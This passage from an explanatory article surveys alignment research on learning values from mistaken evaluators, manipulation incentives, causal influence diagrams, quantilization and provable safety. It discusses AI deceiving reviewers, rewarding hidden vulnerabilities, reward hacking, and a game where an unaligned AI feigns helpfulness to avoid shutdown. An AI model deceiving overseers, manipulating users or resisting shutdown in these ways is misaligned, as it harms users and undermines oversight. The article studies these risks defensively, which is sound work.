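- the true strength of each feature in everything the system might do, written λ(ξ) for a course of events ξ
- the strength that the person believes each feature has after seeing an observation o, written ε(o)
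- the set V of permitted values, which contains every list R of values per unit of each feature that the developers consider possible

What a course of events is really worth to the person, and the rating they give to what they see, are then

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ and F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

with the sums running over the features. If each row of a matrix Λ holds the true strengths for one course of events, and each row of a matrix E holds the believed strengths for one observation, these become G = ΛR and F = ER. The developers know Λ, E, V and the ratings F, and want to find G.

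An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), described beliefs as probabilities over all the sequences of events that might have happened. In one example, a system installs software and can hide error messages, so a person who sees an empty log has to judge how likely it is that the system hid an error. Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire sequences. Ten steps with ten possibilities each make ten billion sequences, while a list of features can be short.

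### A child who rates stories

In an example adapted from Lang and Forré, with made-up features, a child rates four short stories. The child understands the stories, so the believed strengths are correct. The four middle columns are the matrix E.

| Story | Monsters | Animals | Jokes | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
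| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 3 are rated 1 and 0 and differ only in that Story 2 has an animal where Story 3 has a joke, so an animal is worth one point more than a joke. Story 4 has one animal and two jokes and scores 4, so a joke is worth 1 and an animal 2. A moral lesson must then be worth −1 and a monster −2. R = (−2, 2, 1, −1) is therefore the only list of values that fits the ratings (−3, 1, 0, 4).

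Suppose the child hears the opening of a longer story, expects two animals, a joke and no monsters, and rates it 5. The whole story also contains two monsters, so its true value is 5 − 4 = 1. The developers can work this out from the four earlier ratings, even though the child has never rated the whole story and was wrong about what it contained.

### A reviewer who misses a vulnerability

Lang and Forré's second example is about a code reviewer who fails to notice a security vulnerability. In the version below, the reviewer values a working program at 3 and a vulnerability at −5.

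| Program | True strengths (works, vulnerable) | Believed strengths | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, secure | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B, hidden vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| C, obvious vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |

If the reviewer sees only A and B, both rows of E are (1, 0). The value of a working program can be calculated from the ratings as 3, but the value of a vulnerability could be any number t, because E multiplies it by zero. The true value of B, 3 + t, is therefore also undetermined. The ratings are as consistent with t = 10 as with t = −5, and a system trained with t = 10 would insert vulnerabilities on purpose.

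Two lists of values explain the same ratings whenever their difference D satisfies ED = 0. The ambiguity is what these differences do to the true values:

{ΛD : ED = 0, D permitted}

where the permitted values form a linear space, so that differences between them are also permitted. With only A and B, the ambiguity contains (0, t) for every t. Lang and Forré call a model complete when its ambiguity is zero. A model can be complete in their sense and leave out how the person would respond to a joke, a threat or a discount.

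Having the reviewer also rate program C removes the ambiguity. C has a vulnerability so obvious that the reviewer notices it and rates C at −2, so 3 + t = −2 and t = −5. The reviewer still rates B at 3, but the developers can now calculate that it is worth −2.

Lang and Forré prove that the model is complete whenever the true strengths of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of believed strengths from the observations. The model can therefore be complete even if the evaluator misses problems most of the time, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind that can occur. Recognising every kind may become harder as AI systems improve. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier studies that seemed to show that simple methods of supervising AI succeed, and finds that the evaluators probably did well partly because they had information the models lacked.

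Standard training on human ratings assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so that believed and true strengths are equal. With only A and B, exactly one set of values fits the ratings under this assumption, and it gives a vulnerability a value of 0. With C included, no values fit, because B and C have the same true strengths but different ratings. If B and C are equally common, the least-squares fit scores both at 0.5, which still rewards vulnerable programs.

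The method corrects only for false beliefs. Some of the simulated therapy users knowingly rewarded encouragement of violence, so developers who used the method would conclude that these users valued it. The developers could avoid that conclusion by adding a feature such as later regret and assuming that the users underestimated it, but the users' ratings might not show whether that assumption was right.

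### Using a model that isn't the true one

Nobody has a list of the features that an evaluator really uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when another model, with features Ω̂ and matrices Λ̂ and Ê, can stand in for the true one. They say that it covers the true model if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model can. For every permitted list R, there must be a permitted list R̂ such that

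Λ̂R̂ = ΛR and ÊR̂ = ER

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that if a model covers the true one and is complete in their sense, any permitted list R̂ that explains the ratings gives the true values, G = Λ̂R̂. This follows because covering guarantees that some list R̂₀ gives both the observed ratings and the true values. Since the ambiguity is zero, any other list that gives the same ratings also gives the true values.

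Suppose the reviewer thinks of all vulnerabilities as one thing, while the developers' model separates leaked passwords from flaws in database queries. The model still covers the reviewer's, since the developers can give both kinds the same value. But if C leaks a password and no program has an obvious database flaw, the value of database flaws remains unknown. The developers could show the reviewer another program, or permit only lists that give both kinds the same value. Lang and Forré use a similar restriction for a person whose values don't change when a situation is replaced by its mirror image or another symmetrical version.

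Adding features makes it easier to cover the true model but harder to eliminate the ambiguity. A covering model may describe evaluators who don't exist, much as a sound model may include responses that never happen, but it needs enough observations to single out the real evaluator's values. Covering cannot supply missing information, because a complete model can cover the true one only if the true one is already complete in the same sense.

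### Taking the features from a language model

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as the list of features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the foundation model only what the evaluator saw and record its internal activity as ε̂(o).
2. Fit one weight to each number in that activity, so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's ratings.
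3. Give the foundation model the full record of what the system did, record the activity as λ̂(ξ), and apply the same weights to get its true value.

The developers would not have to identify any of the evaluator's features. It's enough that a linear translation from the model's activity to those features exists and is correct for both the true strengths and the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré find some support for this in work on sparse autoencoders, programs that translate a language model's activity linearly into concepts people can recognise.

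Getting the beliefs right is difficult when the foundation model understands more than the evaluator. A model that detects the vulnerability in B will represent it in step 1, even though the reviewer missed it. Lang and Forré offer three ideas. Researchers could start with tasks in which the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, and hide the same information from the model. They could prompt the model with "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or train it further to do so. Or they could use a version of the model from partway through training, which might miss the same things a person would.

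The first idea is close to standard practice, except that while the reward model learns from the ratings, it is given only what the evaluator saw. The other two are more speculative. A language model can imitate a person's answers without sharing that person's beliefs internally. For instance, researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, even when the model's answer is false. However, Lang and Forré point out that the internal activity of Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, can help predict people's brain activity. An earlier version of a model may also miss different things than a human would.

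Developers often collect comparisons instead of scores, which creates a further problem. Comparing A, B and C would show that a vulnerability takes away 5 points, but not how many points a program gets for working, because all three work. Lang and Forré acknowledge that comparisons generally break the guarantee for foundation models, and that only experiments can show how much this matters. They call the proposal preliminary and suggest first trying it on artificial evaluators whose beliefs are known.

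### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, but many things matter only in combination. A vulnerability may be harmless on a disconnected computer and disastrous on a bank's server. Developers can handle this by treating the combination as a feature. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and developers need enough ratings to determine the value of each one that matters.

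The feature list is also finite and fixed in advance. A system under strong optimization may produce something no evaluator has seen, such as a new kind of security flaw. If that feature is missing from both the list and the ratings, the developers may calculate zero ambiguity and still know nothing about its value.

Even with the right features, the method can be very sensitive to errors. Suppose the reviewer only vaguely suspects the vulnerability in C, with a believed strength of 0.1 instead of 1. The rating is then 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the developers have to divide the missing half point by 0.1 to recover the value of −5. If the reviewer rounds the rating up to 3, the developers get 0. If the developers mistakenly think the believed strength was 0.2, they get −2.5. The ambiguity is zero in all these cases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* found that small errors in the model of beliefs do little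 damage in some cases, but Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of their own theory to future work.

A person's beliefs change too. A reviewer who learns about the vulnerability in B will probably look harder next time, so the same program may produce a different belief. The developers could treat everything the reviewer has learned as part of the observation, but they would then need a much larger table of beliefs. Evaluators also form beliefs about what an AI system will be able to do, which *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers. Someone may prefer a risky path because they expect the trained system to follow it perfectly, and training on that preference may end in disaster if the system can't.

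No direct test can confirm that a model covers the true one, because the true one is unknown. A bad fit to the ratings can expose a wrong model, but a good fit proves little. The assumption that the reviewer sees everything fitted the ratings of programs A and B perfectly and failed on program C. A wrong model is more dangerous when a system optimizes the values inferred with it. Lang's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, proves that a reward model with low error on its training data can still lead to large losses once optimization moves the system away from that data.

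### The same behaviour, different values

Developers who want to learn the evaluator's beliefs from behaviour, instead of assuming them, face the problem that evaluators with different beliefs can behave identically. A second reviewer who notices the vulnerability in B, but doesn't mind vulnerabilities that nobody is likely to find, would give the same ratings of 3, 3 and −2 as the first reviewer, who was mistaken about B.

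Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem remains even with a full record of behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains everything the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour π, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then p(R). Their first theorem is that for every behaviour π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with

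p(R) = π

To prove this, let p ignore R and always produce π. The theorem uses definite actions, but the same argument works for response probabilities. A complete model of a person is therefore compatible with every possible set of wants. Whatever a machine does without other information, some set of wants that fits the person's behaviour makes its shortfall from the best result at least half the worst possible shortfall.

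Most of these explanations are absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three of the absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

- The person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, and always succeeds.
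- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a program that generates the behaviour, and no correct explanation can be much shorter, because it can itself be used to generate the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to separate the influence of the digits from that of their preferences for each product.

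This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal support, that sensible explanations are longer. But another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing everything a person wants, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

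Lang and Forré avoid this result by assuming that people give higher ratings to what they believe is better, and that the developers know those beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make these assumptions about one another, and often agree. For example, asking the reviewer whether they noticed the vulnerability would usually settle the question, but only if we assume that the reviewer remembers and answers honestly. A complete model could predict the reviewer's answer but could not justify that assumption.

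Fairly modest assumptions can be enough to infer a lot about what a person wants and believes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a person's movements around a simple map. It assumes that any bias takes a particular form, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the program's range of explanations resembled the range that people gave. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), a correct model of someone's biases can make their behaviour more informative than a rational person's, but wrongly assuming that they are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

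### Manipulation and the record of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their theory to manipulation in an appendix. A complete record of behaviour includes what a person does after seeing a manipulative advertisement. If they buy the product, the record is consistent with their now wanting it, but also with the advertisement having overridden their wants without changing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a given reward function. They say a machine overrides it by putting the person in a situation where the person's behaviour serves that reward function badly. By this definition, a machine that fails to make someone perfectly rational has also overridden their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the definition leaves out mental integrity and self-determination.

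A machine that is unsure which explanation is right may have a reason to manipulate. Suppose a person left alone achieves an average reward of 0.40 per step, the best possible for their existing wants. The machine could give them a new craving that is easy to satisfy completely, for a reward of 1.00, while their old wants fall only to 0.39. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the craving would count as a real want, it expects

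0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.39 ≈ 0.42

which is more than 0.40. The machine would therefore create the craving even though it thinks this is probably not what the person wants.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to match his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but a program that computes the odds from the cards and bets when they are good differs from one that reads Bob's manner and bets when he looks likely to win. An emulation of Alice's brain would preserve this difference, while a model of her outputs might not.

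To use it, researchers would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, which represents Bob's confidence, and which represents winning. Unlike the variables in a program, neurons have no names to indicate what they represent, although even variable names can mislead.

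## Guarantees that do without a detailed model of the person

Nobody can yet read a person's wants and beliefs from their neurons, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require knowing those wants and beliefs. One approach uses a causal diagram to work out whether a system could gain by influencing someone. Another restricts the system to actions that a trusted source might have taken, so that it keeps some of that source's safety. A third keeps knowledge of people out of the system altogether.

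### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Everitt and colleagues use three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a choice the system makes, such as which posts to show.
- A chance node is anything else that can vary, such as a user's opinions.
- A utility node is something the system tries to maximize, such as clicks. No arrows leave it.

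An arrow usually means that one thing directly affects another, but an arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information at the arrow's source when it decides.

Turning the diagram into a full model requires a function for each chance and utility node that calculates the node's value from random noise and the nodes that point to it. The function for opinions, for example, would describe how each post changes each user's mind. The diagram does not specify these functions, which contain all the psychology.

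Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by way of X. Let U be the utility when the system follows its best policy, and let U(X_d) be the utility when everything stays the same except that X takes the value it would have had after decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the system knows,

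E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility

If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. Changing X through the decision then makes no difference to the utility, whatever the functions are. This holds for gullible and sceptical users alike, so among the models that share the diagram, the criterion misses none that have the incentive. If there is such a path, some choice of functions carries the decision's effect along it, so at least one of those models has the incentive. Making the criterion more precise therefore requires knowing more than the diagram's arrows.

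### Clicks and opinions

In Everitt and colleagues' recommender example, the criterion flags the user's opinions because a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path runs from the posts to them because they formed before the system chose the posts.

Here is a version with made-up numbers:

| Posts | Clicks per 100 posts, with original opinions | Clicks per 100 posts, with changed opinions |
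|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 50 | 50 |
| Angry politics | 40 | 70 |

A system rewarded for real clicks shows a user angry political posts and gets 70 clicks. It would have got 40 if the same posts had left the user's opinions unchanged. The other 30 clicks come entirely from changing the user's opinions, so the system has a control incentive on those opinions.

The redesign rewards the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, so the system shows gardening posts, with 50 predicted clicks, instead of angry posts, with 40. Angry posts would still change the user's opinions, but the change would no longer increase the system's reward.

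The redesign works only if the predictions are right. If developers fit the predictor to people who have been reading angry posts for months, it will predict 70 clicks for angry politics, and the redesigned system will show those posts. The user ends up just as angry, although the diagram has no path from opinions to reward. Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

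The predictor is a tractable model of the person, and the system will favour posts whose clicks the predictor overestimates. Many of these errors will only lead the system to show posts that bore the user. An error that hides the effect of earlier posts is more serious, because it restores the behaviour that the redesign was meant to prevent.

### Leaving delicate things out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the redesign. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs may be an example, since it may be unethical to build a ranking of them into a machine. Designers remove the system's incentive to change users' beliefs, so they don't have to decide which beliefs users should have.

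Let Z be the delicate part of the world, a an action and ā a default action. An ordinary system maximizes U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is what Z becomes after a. A path-specific objective is to maximize

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The score counts all the action's other effects, but treats the delicate part as if the system had taken the default action. The recommender redesign is a simple case in which the score holds opinions at their starting values. Designers can also use a rule for how opinions normally change, or simulate what would have happened under a trusted default policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled choice, but for opinions it requires a model of how people change their minds.

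In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it gains nothing from pushing and takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. The objective stops the agent from using the person as a means, but doesn't make it care what happens to them.

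Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop the change. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which makes them like it even more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

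Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically even when many sources try to influence them. But if the content that most interests someone also radicalises them, a system that only tries to interest them will radicalise them anyway. A single counterexample can disprove stability, but proving it remains an open problem.

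Stability is a claim about human psychology, and the diagram contains no evidence for it. Removing the path may be enough to prevent manipulation if manipulation requires an incentive or an intention, but if accidentally exploiting someone's judgement also counts, a proof about incentives doesn't guarantee that manipulation won't occur.

### Mistakes in the diagram

The criterion also depends on the diagram's arrows being correct. Suppose developers refit the recommender's predictor every week using the latest clicks. Posts then affect opinions, opinions affect this week's clicks, and those clicks affect next week's predictor and rewards. A system rewarded over several weeks can again gain by changing opinions, but a diagram that omits the retraining won't show this.

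Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from the system's design, and an engineer could find this one by reading the code. Other paths run through people. For example, angry users might share more posts, which might attract new users and so raise the total number of predicted clicks. Finding that path requires knowing how angry people behave.

A missing node causes a similar problem. If designers hold opinions fixed but loneliness also makes people click, a system can still gain by making its users lonely.

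Merging two variables into one node is safer. If a path runs through either variable, it also runs through the merged node, so the criterion still flags it. But merging causes false alarms. For example, if a tutoring program is rewarded for exam results and the model has a single node for the student's state of mind, the criterion flags that node whether the program explains algebra or frightens the student into studying. Removing the path would stop the teaching along with the fear. To remove only the fear, designers would need separate nodes for fear and understanding, and would need to know how each affects the other.

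In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw their own diagrams before acting and revise them based on the results. This may reveal paths the designers overlooked, but any guarantee depends on the language model's knowledge of people.

Designers can also remove many paths at once by limiting how far ahead a system's rewards reach. In *MONA* (2025), each action receives only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Using the control criterion, the paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them. This would remove the incentive to win someone's trust over twenty messages in order to exploit it in the twenty-first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the method can prevent reward hacking over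 several steps in language-model agents. However, the overseer's current approval is still on a path to the reward, so an action that immediately misleads the overseer can still be rewarded.

### Deception as a game

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies deception using diagrams in which each player has decision and utility nodes. In one game, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system knows which. The system decides whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 points for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It also gets 1 point if it helps when aligned or refuses when unaligned, and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 point for leaving an aligned system on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise.

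If the human shuts down systems that refuse to help, an unaligned system gets 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping. Aligned and unaligned systems therefore both help, so the human can't tell which type they have. In the outcome that Ward and colleagues analyse, the human never shuts the system down and gets 0 points on average, compared with 1 if they could see its type.

By this definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about its type because its best strategy changes what the human does, it would lose this influence if the human could see its type, and the human would then act differently. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, so there is no need to measure them. But the analysis replaces detailed psychology with perfect rationality. It assumes that the human makes the best possible response to the system's strategy, so it may miss tricks that work only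 on people who reason badly.

The same definition covers some deception that the control criterion doesn't cover. In another example, a system has to predict whether a diamond is in a vault and is rewarded only for precision. It reports coordinates that no human can interpret, so the human has to guess. The system gains nothing from the guess, so it has no control incentive on it, but Ward and colleagues still count this as an incentive to deceive that arises as a side effect.

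*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception more narrowly: the deceiver must intentionally cause the target's decision, and the target must believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intention has the same graphical criteria as a control incentive. The system with the vault therefore doesn't deceive anyone in this sense, because no path to its reward passes through the human's guess. Developers who check for such paths can rule out intentional deception, but their users may still be misled.

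### Choosing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilization proposal doesn't require tracing how a system affects people. Developers start with a distribution D of actions that they trust, such as the replies a careful human adviser might write. They rank the actions by a score, and the system picks at random from the top fraction q (the best-scoring 1% if q = 0.01), keeping the relative probabilities of D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the institute where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes its score.

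The actions in the top fraction originally had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. All other actions drop to zero. The probability Q(a) that the system chooses an action a therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a proof that also covers an action on the boundary. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all actions gives

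Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under D. If h(a) is 1 for manipulative actions and 0 for all others, this bound limits the probability of manipulation, as the weaker version of the manipulation guarantee requires.

This proof does not use the score, so the limit holds even if the score comes from a very poor model of the person or from an enemy. An optimizer that exploits the model's errors can make harmful actions at most 1/q times as likely.

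If developers know only the average harm under D, no other method can guarantee more. Any method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this result the important part of Taylor's work, since developers already have other ways to keep a system close to a trusted one.

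Developers who train chatbots on human approval often penalise the KL divergence from the original chatbot, which gives much weaker protection against rare actions than quantilization does. Suppose the original manipulates people in one reply in a million. A new chatbot could manipulate them in one reply in ten with a KL divergence of only about 1.06. Quantilization with q = 0.01 has a larger KL divergence, about 4.6, but limits manipulation to one reply in 10,000.

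Drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest score gives a similar limit. A reply can be kept only if the system draws it, so no reply becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

### Ten thousand replies

One in 10,000 sounds safe for a single reply. But over 10,000 replies, the limit on the probability of at least one manipulation is

10,000 × (1/10,000) = 1

which rules out nothing. If the system really did manipulate at the maximum rate, and each reply were independent, the probability would be about 63%. Even at one reply per user per week, a service with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would send 10,000 replies about every 12 seconds.

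Keeping the probability of manipulation below 1% over 10,000 replies with q = 0.01 would require the trusted adviser to manipulate people at most once in 100 million replies. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300 million of the adviser's replies, judge every one correctly, and find no manipulation.

The limit is even weaker when replies cause harm in combination. Ten harmless-looking messages may together isolate someone from their friends. If the system quantilizes each message separately with q = 0.01, a given series of ten can be up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as under D.

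Developers could instead quantilize whole conversation strategies, so that no strategy becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. But over ten messages, choosing from the top 1% of strategies allows only about as much selection as choosing each message from the top 63%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles repeated decisions efficiently, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which isn't true of gradual manipulation.

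### Whom to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected each apple. The paper then asks where trusted distributions come from.

For conversation, the obvious source of replies is people, who sometimes manipulate each other. If one human reply in 1,000 is manipulative, q = 0.01 limits the rate among selected replies only to one in ten. The rate reaches one in ten if all the manipulative replies score in the top 1%, which is plausible when the score is approval and manipulation wins approval. If one human reply in 100 is manipulative, all of the top 1% could be manipulative.

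Developers therefore need to know how often the trusted source manipulates people, but not how. Measuring that frequency still requires a definition of manipulation and a reliable way to recognise it.

Developers rarely have the trusted distribution itself. They usually have samples of human behaviour and train a model to imitate it. If this model gives bizarre replies a total probability of one in 10,000, and those replies score well, quantilization with q = 0.01 can raise their share to 1%. Carey proves that the possible loss has no limit if a system can take actions that have zero probability under the true distribution.

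Unmeasured benefits can also hide harm. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions improve people's lives by 100 points and the other half worsen them by 100, so the average effect is zero. A system with q = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. Carey shows that the guarantee needs an upper limit on how much good the unmeasured effects can do. This problem would affect a guarantee about people's overall welfare, but not one about the number of manipulative replies, because a helpful reply doesn't cancel a manipulative one in the count.

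Carey tested quantilization on three simple computer games with misleading scores. In all three, it did better than a system that maximized the score. But it clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting optimization in general would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure. The trade-off is particularly difficult for manipulation. A smaller q makes the system more useful but weakens the guarantee in proportion, so a service with many users has to choose a q close to 1 or find an extremely safe source to imitate.

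### Keeping models of people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for more research on AI systems that don't model people at all. They use "human model" to mean anything that represents how people think or judge, including a program that predicts whether people will approve of a result.

Their main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system has learned about the people checking it. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and experts judge the design. A convincing design is good evidence of a good network if the system has no information about the experts, but if it has learned what convinces them, it may have found a bad design that looks good.

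Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all designs are good and experts approve 90% of the good ones. If a system without a human model gets approval for 5% of its bad designs, an approved design has a 95% chance of being good. If a system with a human model gets approval for 80% of its bad designs, that chance falls to 53%, even though the experts are equally careful in both cases.

Even if developers leave out the human model, they may select a system that fools the experts if they keep rejecting and changing designs until one passes. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats this as a weaker pressure, because it acts only when people check a design, whereas a system with a human model can search for convincing designs all the time.

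Another argument is that human modelling makes ordinary programming mistakes more dangerous. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, a system that solves puzzles will solve them badly, while one that serves people's preferences may work against them. Kumar and Garrabrant also write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A program that can predict how someone will respond to each message needs only a different objective to choose the message that best manipulates them. The trust-game experiment supports this, since the same network produced both the selfish adversary and the fair one.

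Avoiding human models has substantial drawbacks. A system without a human model can prove theorems, and a program can check the proofs without any information about their readers. But most useful tasks are harder to specify. A transport network, for example, has to suit its passengers, and a list of requirements written by hand will probably leave out things they care about. Without a human model, a system may also be less capable at other work that draws on human ways of thinking.

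An AI system can also learn to model people without anyone intending it. A task often contains information about the people who set it, and even puzzles reveal something about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Avoiding human text and video rules out the usual way of building chatbots, and a chatbot that knew nothing about people could hardly hold a conversation.

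Human supervision also conflicts with avoiding human models. People may need to inspect a system's reasoning to make sure it is safe, but a system trained to satisfy its inspectors will tend to learn about them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, and then either model people very well or not at all. Only the first option is realistic for a system that talks to people. Even the system with the diamond could not choose an answer its reader would understand unless it or its designers had some information about that reader.

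## Proving safety over a world model that contains people

Any proof that a chatbot is safe depends on assumptions about the people it talks to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose stating such assumptions openly and building proofs from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what each of the system's actions could lead to.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
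- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They want AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that testing alone can't show that a system meets them. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

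In their formal definition, a world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each world model and each policy π, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. For manipulation, this number could be the highest probability, across all the distributions in the set, that the system manipulates the person. The verifier would then have to prove that

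ψ(π, m) ≤ δ

for some small δ.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to a chatbot's user.

| Level | World model | Possible version for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Centaur |
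| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes psychological theories |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An audited theory of how messages change beliefs |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A simplified brain model derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A rule about the messages themselves, whoever reads them |

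A system can model different parts of the world at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that Level 5 might suit a system's sensors, but say that nobody will be able to apply that rigour to social phenomena. They also point out that perfect physics would not be enough, because it does not determine facts such as the initial condition of someone's cells. A Level 4 model of a person would likewise need that person's memories.

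### Writing the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot that must never give harmful advice to show how hard specifications can be. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

An appendix to the proposal sketches a definition of harm in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have caused a better one. Preventing harm in this sense would not prevent all manipulation. If a chatbot invents a deadline to get someone to go to a useful medical check-up, the outcome may be better than the default, but the chatbot has still deceived them.

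*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a simpler requirement that every sentence an AI assistant says must be true given the state of the world and what the assistant has observed. Checking this requires facts about the world but no model of the listener. The requirement would rule out the invented deadline, but not a set of true sentences chosen to mislead.

Another option is to train a neural network to recognise manipulation and use its output as a term in the specification. The proof would then show only that the network never detects manipulation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a strong optimizer is working against it.

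### Can anyone model people well enough?

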